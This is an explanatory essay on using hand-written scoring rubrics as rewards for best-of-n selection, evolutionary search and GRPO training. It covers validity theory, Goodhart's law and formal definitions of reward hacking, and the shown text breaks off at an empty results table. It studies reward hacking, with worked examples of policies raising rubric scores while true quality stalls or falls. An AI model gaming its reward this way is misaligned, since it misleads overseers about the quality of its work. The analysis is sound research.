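# Hand-designed scoring rubrics as objectives for automated search and self-improvement

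## What a scoring rubric is and how a program optimises it

A scoring rubric is a list of requirements for a piece of work, with points for each requirement and a rule for combining the results into one score. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and exam answers. AI developers first wrote them for language models to compare different models' answers and, since about 2025, have also used them to train the models. In training, a program checks each answer against the rubric and then adjusts the model so that later answers score higher.

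Each requirement on the list is a *criterion*, and the points beside it are its *weight*. A *judge*, either a person or another language model, decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The rule for combining the verdicts is the *aggregation*. Papers use these words loosely, and several call a single criterion "a rubric". For example, *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts 4,014 "rubrics" in a benchmark for AI research assistants, but these are individual criteria, divided among 203 lists of about twenty each.

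The score is a stand-in, or *proxy*, for the *target quality*, which is what the designers want from the work but is harder to measure. An *optimiser* is any procedure that changes answers, prompts, code or model parameters to raise the score. It works only on the proxy. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the proxy rises while the target quality stagnates or falls.

People use rubrics as a stand-in because many tasks have no answer key. A short program can check whether a sum comes to 42 or whether code passes its tests, and developers already train models on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such program exists for medical advice or a literature review. A developer could ask a judge for one overall mark out of ten, or train a reward model, which is a network that learns from many human choices between pairs of answers, but neither method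 shows the reasons for a mark. With a rubric, a doctor can read the criteria, remove a bad one and change a weight. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, add that a verdict on each criterion shows which requirement an answer failed, unlike a single overall mark. Rubrics have some use even where an answer key exists because, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, a check on the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind it.

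### The weighted sum

Suppose a parent writes to a medical chatbot that their baby has a fever. A small rubric for the reply might look like this.

| | The reply… | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | says when to seek urgent care | 4 |
| B | explains how to take the baby's temperature | 2 |
| C | gives advice on fluids | 2 |
| D | names likely causes | 1 |
| E | closes in a friendly way | 1 |

The usual aggregation adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets and divides by the total:

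score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a weight, and each c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The division puts all scores on the same scale, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than one with five. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the reward for training a model this way and note that an answer key is the special case of one criterion with a weight of 1.

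A reply that meets only A scores 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. A reply that meets B, C, D and E but never mentions urgent care scores 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Most doctors would presumably prefer the reply with the lower score. Adding up the points allows *compensation*, which means points from other criteria can make up for a missed one. Here, four lesser criteria outweigh the most important one. Some other rules don't let anything make up for a missing A.

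Many rubrics also contain negative criteria, which subtract points for mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's version of the formula, penalties reduce the numerator, but only positive weights count in the denominator. The program then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. Suppose the fever rubric also had a criterion F, worth −3, for recommending a dose of medicine without asking the baby's weight. A reply that meets every criterion, including F, scores (10 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A reply with only the friendly close and the careless dose comes to −0.2, and one with only the fluids advice and the careless dose comes to −0.1, so both score 0. An optimiser that sees only the final scores can't tell that the second reply is better.

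Designers can avoid negative numbers by turning the mistake around and paying for its absence, which is what Gunjal and colleagues did in their training runs ("The response avoids misinformation"). This looks like a matter of wording but it changes the scores. If the fever rubric pays 3 points for *not* recommending a careless dose, the total becomes 13, and a reply that contains a friendly close and nothing else scores 4 ÷ 13, about 0.31, instead of 0.1. Signs are also easy to get wrong. One chemistry rubric that they print attaches −1 to a line beginning "The answer must not", so a judge who reads the line literally would take a point from an answer for obeying it. (The training runs replaced these numbers with fixed weights for each category of criterion, so the slip did not reach the reward.)

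The judge can rule on each criterion separately and leave a program to add up the points, which Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. Or it can read the whole list and return one overall score, which they call implicit aggregation. In that case the rubric guides the judge but no formula connects the criteria to the score, so nobody can look up how many points an answer lost for a missing A. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with implicit aggregation.

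### Three ways to raise the score

The simplest optimiser leaves the model as it is. In *best-of-n* selection the model writes n answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them all, and the program keeps the answer with the highest score. Take four replies to the parent:

| Reply | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| 3 | A, E | 0.5 | +0.45 |
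| 4 | B, D | 0.3 | −1.34 |

Best-of-four sends reply 2. The last column is for the training method described below. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) stresses that only the order of the scores within one prompt affects the choice, so a judge can score every reply too generously without doing harm, as long as it doesn't give many equal scores. In a worked example from that paper, the best of four answers has a true quality of 0.90, but if the judge gives all four the top score, the program in effect picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average. The program therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, and the selection experiment in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) keeps whichever of the tied answers the model wrote first.

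A rubric flaw that hardly matters for grading can decide nearly every output once a program selects on the score, even with a procedure as mild as best-of-n sampling. Suppose one reply in twenty has an odd feature that the judge rewards above everything else. Someone who grades single replies sees it 5 per cent of the time. With best-of-16, the chance that at least one sample has the feature, and therefore wins, is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. With best-of-64, it is 96 per cent.

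*Evolutionary search* works on something that persists from one answer to the next, usually a program or a prompt. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code, illustrates the procedure. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a loop that starts with a person supplying instructions, a first program and an evaluator that assigns scores. The system draws earlier programs from a database and asks a language model to modify them. It compiles, scores and ranks the new versions, then returns only the top-ranked correct ones to the database for the next round. Some rules maintain variety, for example by letting separate populations develop side by side, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

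AlphaEvolve's evaluator is ordinary code that runs the candidate and measures the result. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as deterministic. A rubric can replace this evaluator, but then a language model usually assigns the scores, and it may score the same candidate differently a second time. A search that keeps only the top-ranked candidates will therefore keep some that scored well by chance.

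A program that optimises a prompt can use more than the score. *GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser in which a language model describes what went wrong in earlier attempts and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The paper reports that this optimiser beat GRPO, the training method described next, by an average of 6 per cent across six tasks, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. The evaluation includes competition mathematics, which has answer keys, so the comparison does not establish how the two methods would perform on a rubric score.

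Rao and Callison-Burch tested a simple version of this with a rubric. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote peer reviews of ten scientific papers, and the reviews were graded on ten criteria. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. A second model then rewrote the instruction once, using the list of failed criteria, and the score rose to 0.85, about level with an instruction that experts had prepared (0.82). On fresh reviews with a different judge, the same step raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74, which is less than half the earlier gain and below the 0.78 of the experts' instruction. Ten papers are too few to rely on the exact figures, but the mechanism is clear. The second model is given the failed criteria and can write them into the instruction. In the fever example, the prompt would soon include a line such as "always explain how to take a temperature".

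*Reinforcement learning* changes the model itself. Here the model is the *policy*, a rule for producing responses, and training shifts its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Most of the rubric experiments use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the current policy writes a group of responses, and a reward function scores them. The program then computes an *advantage* for each response:

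advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. Older methods trained an extra model, often as large as the policy, to predict how well a response would score. GRPO uses the group's average instead. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question, and Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16.

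The four replies above have an average score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.11, which gives the advantages in the last column of the table. Training pushes the policy strongly towards reply 2, which doesn't mention urgent care. It pushes the policy away from reply 1, which contains only the most important advice, and mildly towards reply 3, which adds a friendly close to that advice.

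Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in score produce large advantages when the scores in a group are close together. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among GRPO's biases. Suppose that later in training three replies meet B to E, scoring 0.6, and a fourth lacks only the friendly close, scoring 0.5. The fourth reply's advantage is −1.73, so one point for a friendly close changes the policy more than anything in the first group did. If all the replies tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the prompt from the score. Similarly, if no reply in a group mentions urgent care, the policy can't learn from that group to mention it, even though doing so is worth 4 points.

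### From marking to training

Rubrics in education are either *holistic* or *analytic*. Graders using a holistic rubric give one overall grade against a description, while those using an analytic rubric, the kind discussed here, score each criterion separately. RiceChem, an analytic example now used in AI research, is a set of 1,240 long answers by college chemistry students, which human graders marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. The data did not include the weights, so Rao and Callison-Burch inferred them from the marks. For three of the four questions, a weighted sum with weights close to whole numbers accounted for at least 98.5 per cent of the variation in marks, which shows that the graders were adding up points on those questions.

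Developers used written standards to train language models before they used weighted lists. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a short set of written principles, then compared pairs of answers by the same principles. Those comparisons supplied the training signal for harmlessness. The principles were general and carried no points. Lists written for individual prompts came later.

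HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, did this for medicine on a large scale. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, for which physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, and OpenAI used a language model, GPT-4.1, as the judge. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's lists to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. In those lists, 85 per cent of the criteria were specific to the conversation, 70 per cent described content to include and the rest described content to avoid. The median list had twelve criteria. A later medical benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), required its physicians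 to set weights according to clinical importance and the harm an error could do, regardless of the answer's expected length, and to ensure that no medical claim could earn points twice.

Physicians sometimes disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even when the list of criteria is fixed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases from HealthBench's published data, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Typically two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Agreement ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, both between physicians and between the model judge and the physicians. All of these verdicts concern the 34 consensus criteria, so they do not show how well a second physician would agree on the conversation-specific criteria that make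 up most of the benchmark. The experts who tested the LIFESEARCH criteria agreed rather more, with a kappa of 0.715 over 402 criteria, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues had asked for objective criteria, and about 40 per cent of theirs name a figure, an event or a document. That may well help, although the tasks differ too much for a clean comparison.

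Gunjal and colleagues then used lists of this kind as a reward. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts with reference answers, and had OpenAI models use each answer to write a rubric, with seven or eight criteria on average. The models labelled each criterion, and the researchers set the weight for each label by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. This produced relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, over training on a plain mark out of ten.

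Those gains came from the implicit variant, in which the judge read the rubric and gave one rating. The researchers describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to inspect but potentially "brittle". In a smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts, they also tested the effects of rubrics and reference answers separately. Training on the plain mark gave a score of 23.9 per cent. The score was 31.7 when the judge saw a reference answer instead of a rubric, 32.0 with a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9 with a rubric written from one. Each alone therefore added about eight points, and the two together added twelve. The physicians' own rubrics did about as well as the machine-written ones, at 34.8. Removing the importance labels did not lower the score (38.8 without them, 37.2 with them). GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the improvement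 there could come from learning what that particular judge rates highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but avoids this problem, because multiple-choice questions have right answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch optimised the weighted sum itself in a small run, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 321 prompts with expert-written criteria. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. However, they had used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates the result. When they generated new answers and changed the judge, the gain shrank to 0.023, too small to distinguish from noise.

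*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) builds a similar reward by a different method. Small models answered each of 130,000 user instructions with varying success, and a large model then listed the ways an answer could fail, giving each an importance weight from 0 to 100. The judge scored every answer from 0 to 100 on each item, averaged over 25 readings, and short programs helped with items that code can check, such as whether a given word appears. The weighted average determined which of two answers was better. Instead of GRPO, training used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other. In early trials the trained model sometimes gave an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added an item to every list, at full weight, that requires a direct reply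 to the request.

The checklist reward improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 71.4 to 75.3 per cent, and on InFoBench the share of requirements it met rose from 78.1 to 84.1 per cent. When the same large judge scored responses without a checklist, training on its scores left the model slightly worse than before on both tests. Two specially trained reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, had mixed effects, although Skywork did much better than the checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. The researchers also measured how often each scorer picks the answer marked as better in RewardBench, a standard collection of labelled pairs. On reasoning prompts the checklists did so 88.5 per cent of the time, against 98.1 for Skywork and 97.3 for ArmoRM. Yet training with either reward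 model produced a weaker model than training with the checklists on all three instruction-following benchmarks.

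## Validity as a measure and validity as a target

People use rubric scores to measure how good an answer is and to steer an optimiser towards higher-scoring answers. The usual check on a rubric compares its scores with experts' verdicts, which directly tests only the first use. Researchers in education and psychology have a vocabulary for working out what such a check establishes.

A score is *reliable* to the degree that repeated or independent scoring gives the same result. It is *valid* to the degree that evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models as judges and connects it with two kinds of error. Random error makes a score less reliable, as when the same reply gets 0.6 one day and 0.5 the next. Systematic error makes a score less valid, and scoring the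 reply again doesn't reveal it. For example, a judge that accepts any mention of a hospital as advice on when to seek urgent care will make the same mistake every time. A judge that gives nearly every reply the same verdict is even more consistent.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew an earlier finding because of a systematic measurement error. Three AI agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. The original judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts. The hallucination rate it measured rose from 0.289 when the agents exchanged no messages to 0.554 when each agent read everything the others wrote, which suggested that the wrong city was spreading through the team. But many of the flagged sentences mentioned the wrong city only to report that a teammate had named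 it. Three judges from different vendors relabelled 1,832 outputs, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to someone else. They agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.763), though no human has yet checked their labels. The increase in asserted errors was indistinguishable from zero, but when Rodrigues counted mere mentions, the same labels reproduced most of the old effect. The measurement error grew with the treatment because agents that read each other's messages quote each other more, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise. An optimiser set to lower the original rate would presumably have taught the agents to stop reporting each other's mistakes.

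Validity comes in several kinds, and Chehbouni and colleagues list seven. Four of them matter most for rubrics:

- *Content validity* is a matter of coverage. The fever rubric has no criterion about the baby's age, although a fever in a newborn is far more urgent than one in a toddler.
- *Convergent validity* means that the score rises and falls with other measures of the same thing, such as paediatricians' overall marks for the same replies.
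- *Predictive validity* means that the score predicts something observable that ought to follow from quality, for instance whether parents who read a high-scoring reply go to hospital when they should.
- *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the score. If a developer trains on the fever rubric and the replies swell until tired parents stop reading them, that counts against this use of the rubric, however well its scores matched the paediatricians' marks beforehand.

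Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, held that validity is a property of an interpretation or use of test scores, not of the test itself. For example, a vocabulary test can be a fair measure of how well children read, then become a poor one when schools hand out the word list. Kane's method was to write out the inferences that lead from a performance to a score and from the score to a decision, then look for the weakest one. On this view, a developer who wants to optimise a score already validated for grading needs a separate argument, because optimisation is a new use.

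### From agreement to optimisation

Developers seldom write that argument down, but it usually runs like this:

1. On a sample of answers, the rubric's scores agree with the judgement of experts.
2. The answers that an optimiser produces resemble that sample.
3. So an optimiser that raises the score also raises quality.

The first premise is easy to test, but the test is only as reliable as the experts' verdicts, and the physicians in HealthBench's data disagreed with each other in more than a fifth of cases. Chehbouni and colleagues found a further problem in SummEval, a benchmark often used to compare model judges with people. The original annotators rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries together. Later studies gave their model judges other definitions of fluency, or none, and scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A high correlation between such ratings shows that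 they move together but doesn't establish what either of them measures. The correlation is also an average over the sample, so ordinary answers dominate it.

The second premise is harder to believe, because an optimiser is useful only if it produces something other than typical answers. Best-of-n selection draws every candidate from the original model but picks the winner from the extreme end of the scores. Training also changes what the model writes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but this connection breaks down once the policy produces unfamiliar outputs.

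*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which both premises look sound but the conclusion fails. A model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The reward is 60 per cent acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature, and the third answer has so much of that feature that it earns the highest reward. On an ordinary sample the reward looks informative, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third rarely appears. Strong optimisation makes the model give the third answer, which is the least acceptable.

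*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning in which the proxy reward was designed to score only surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The run shows that a proxy can rise while the true reward barely changes, but it doesn't show how often that happens with a carefully written rubric, because this proxy scored only surface features.

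### Selecting on a score with independent error

Whether the conclusion follows depends largely on what kind of error the score contains. The simplest case favours the argument. Suppose that

score = target quality + error

and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give the correlation between score and target as 1 ÷ √(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target. Here that comes to 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71, which would be a respectable result in a comparison with experts.

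Now draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values is 3.24 on average. The score has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. To find out how much of this is real, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply to reward models. With both means at zero, it reads:

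expected quality = score × variance of target ÷ (variance of target + variance of error)

When quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so the winner's quality is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the other 2.3 in its score is error. A program that could select on quality directly would have reached 3.24. The error removes roughly 30 per cent of the possible gain, and the score overstates the actual gain by a factor of two. But because the error is independent and normal, expected quality is a fixed fraction of the score, so a higher score always means a higher expected quality.

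The rubric will still look worse after selection. Among the top-scoring thousandth of candidates, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.25, so someone who checked the rubric on those answers alone might conclude that it had stopped working. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, because the correlation shrinks towards zero while quality keeps rising. The paper also allows quality and error to depend on each other. If a is the variance of quality, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the share of a high score that reflects real quality becomes (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c). The numerator is the covariance of quality and score, which is positive whenever the two correlate positively in an ordinary sample. If quality and error were jointly normal,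 agreement with experts would therefore be nearly all the evidence a developer needed.

### Rare errors and errors made to order

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 contains something that earns 10 extra points from the judge, whatever the candidate's quality. In an ordinary sample the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.69, which nobody would notice, but the effect on selection is much larger.

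| Candidates | Winner's quality, normal error only | Winner's quality, with the rare bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

With 1,000 candidates, the bonus decides the winner about 63 per cent of the time, so going from 100 candidates to 1,000 makes the chosen answer worse. An expert panel that graded 200 answers beforehand would have had an 18 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once.

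*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes this mathematically for *heavy-tailed* error, in which extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. It proves that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, increasingly strict selection brings expected quality back to that of an unselected answer. A very high score is then far more likely to come from large error than from high quality. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper bound, expected quality instead rises without limit.

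The penalty that keeps a policy close to its reference copy doesn't prevent the failure. A policy can very rarely give an answer with an extremely high score, which greatly raises its average score but barely increases the penalty. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the expected reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of n.

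El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied cases where quality lies between 0 and 1 and large errors follow a power law. As selection tightens, expected quality first rises and then drops sharply, and the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top candidates. They derive a rule of thumb from such cases. With an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can do harm. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, a correlation of 0.71 would allow no selection at all.

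Rubric scores usually have a maximum, and a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues accept that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, in a passage they call somewhat speculative, that with a bounded score the danger comes from the lower tail of the target. A maximum score doesn't limit how much harm a reply can do. For example, two replies to the worried parent can both score 1.0 even though one of them also recommends a dangerous home remedy that no criterion mentions.

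So far the error has been independent of quality, which is unlikely for a real rubric. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence alone limits how far selection can raise quality. Quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average receive normal error with a variance of 4, and all other answers receive none. The error averages zero at every level of quality, and the score still correlates with quality at about 0.52. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers, because about one in 30,000 of them has an error of 8 or more, while a quality of 8 practically never occurs. As selection gets stronger, expected quality levels off at 1. (Their footnote puts the limit at 0, but it should be 1, because the better middling answers need less error to reach a given score.) El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case,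 in which the error varies most for the worst answers. Selection then drives quality down without limit, even though the error again averages zero at every level.

Training, unlike selection, can make the responses that a judge misscores more common. If the rare bonus comes from a phrase that the judge overrates, GRPO gives a large positive advantage to any response that contains it. In a single pass over Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, a response with a frequency of one in 1,000 would appear in roughly 300 of the 20,000 groups even if training never made it more common, and training would make it more common each time. Eventually every response might contain the phrase, no matter how rare it was in the experts' sample.

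### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers discuss these failures as Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart for his 1975 work on monetary policy. In its popular wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that this wording combines.

The calculation with normal error shows the *regressional* kind. Selecting for any imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind to beat, since someone who knows how noisy the score is can discount it by the right fraction.

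In the *extremal* kind, selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A reply that names two or three likely causes of a fever may well be better than one that names none, but naming forty does not make it better still. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference to interpolation versus extrapolation, and describes this kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt.

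*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on the measure without changing the cause of quality. In ordinary replies, a line about urgent care might show that the writer read the parent's message closely. A developer can train the model to include that line without making it read messages more closely.

In the *adversarial* kind, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Training on a rubric is similar because the developer rewards the policy for points, and the policy learns the easiest way to earn them.

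Gao and colleagues had measured the combined effect in 2022 for learned reward models, before developers trained on rubrics. Human verdicts on every optimised answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the humans. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against the small models and watched the large one's score, which rose, levelled off and fell. Two formulas fitted the curves:

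best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the large model's score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's. The coefficient α sets the early gain and β sets the later decline, so for best-of-n the peak comes at d = α ÷ 2β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better results. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping early.

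Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal error can't explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues later looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones, at least on text written by a language model. They think dependence is the better explanation, meaning that whatever inflates the score also tends to make the answer worse, though they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. The curves also leave out any difference between the large reward model's scores and what people want. The coefficients were fitted to networks trained on comparisons, so they don't predict where quality would peak for a handwritten list of criteria.

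### When a proxy counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however the optimiser proceeds. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average rewards that a policy earns under the two reward functions. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other.

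The paper's main example is a cleaning robot scored in the same way as a rubric with three criteria. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot earns one point for each room. The points are crude, but a set of rooms that earns more points is never worth less to the owner. This is no longer true if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together earn two points but are worth 2.5, while the kitchen earns only one point. The fever rubric has the same defect if a doctor values criterion A above the other four together. Leaving rooms out of the scoring can also make the proxy hackable, depending on the combined value of the missing rooms.

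A language model, however, gives different answers with different probabilities, which makes the condition much harder to satisfy. Take three answers with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1 and rubric scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. The rubric ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 0.5 in quality and 0.9 in score. A policy that gives the best answer 60 per cent of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 0.6 on both. The second policy is better, but the rubric scores the first higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is constant. For a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

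By this standard practically every rubric is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, even if no optimiser would ever encounter them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer worries about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. The *Correlated Proxies* definition also has a gap, since a training run that raises the score without changing quality doesn't count as hacking.

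### How far the inference can be defended

A defender of the usual argument can drop the claim that a higher score always means higher quality, and claim only that moderate optimisation helps. Much of the theory supports this. In the example with the rare bonus, which was built to go wrong, selection among 100 candidates still gained 1.6 standard deviations, and even at 10,000 the winner was better than an average answer. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking in practice. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general version, called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy containing that much information improves on present performance if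 the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The same paper predicts catastrophe with a sufficiently capable agent, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information.

This defence seems right but incomplete. Gunjal and colleagues' gain on the multiple-choice science test is some direct evidence for it, but developers would also need to know how much optimisation is moderate, and they can't learn that from agreement on ordinary samples. The turning point depends on rare errors and on errors that the optimiser has yet to discover. Experts would have to grade about 3,000 randomly chosen answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 error even once, and this still wouldn't reveal errors that appear only after training has changed the model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) tries to find the limit for best-of-n by checking whether the candidates with the highest proxy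 ranks in a fixed pool still have the highest true utility. It then uses held-out data to validate a rule for how many candidates to draw. The method needs true outcomes for the candidates, which developers lack when they turn to a rubric.

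## Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's errors

A rising score can mislead because of errors in the judge or in the rubric. Suppose training raises the average score for fever replies from 0.5 to 0.9. The judge may now be crediting criteria that the replies don't meet, for instance by accepting "keep an eye on her" as advice on when to seek urgent care. Or the replies may meet the criteria but still be worse, because they run to three pages and contain two false statements that no criterion covers. A more accurate judge would reject the vague advice, but using one wouldn't shorten the replies or remove the false statements.

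*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge's errors from the rubric's with two comparisons. In the first, the training judge and a panel of stronger judges score the same responses against the same rubric, so any difference comes from the judging. In the second, the panel compares two responses with the rubric and without it. If the panel prefers one response with the rubric and the other without it, the fault is probably in the rubric.

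### Points for criteria that were not met

In the main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a large machine-generated collection. In each domain they trained it once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, and kept all other settings the same. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. The panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never entered the reward.

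Every 25 training steps the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of these new points that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge finds it met now but did not find it met 25 steps earlier. Suppose the judge newly credits A, B and E in the fever rubric, which carry 4, 2 and 1 points, and A is the only one that all three panel members reject. The rate is then 4 of the 7 new points, or 57 per cent. If one panel member accepted A, the rate would be zero, so the measure is conservative. Counting only new points separates what training is teaching the policy from what the model already did.

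| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel's majority | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
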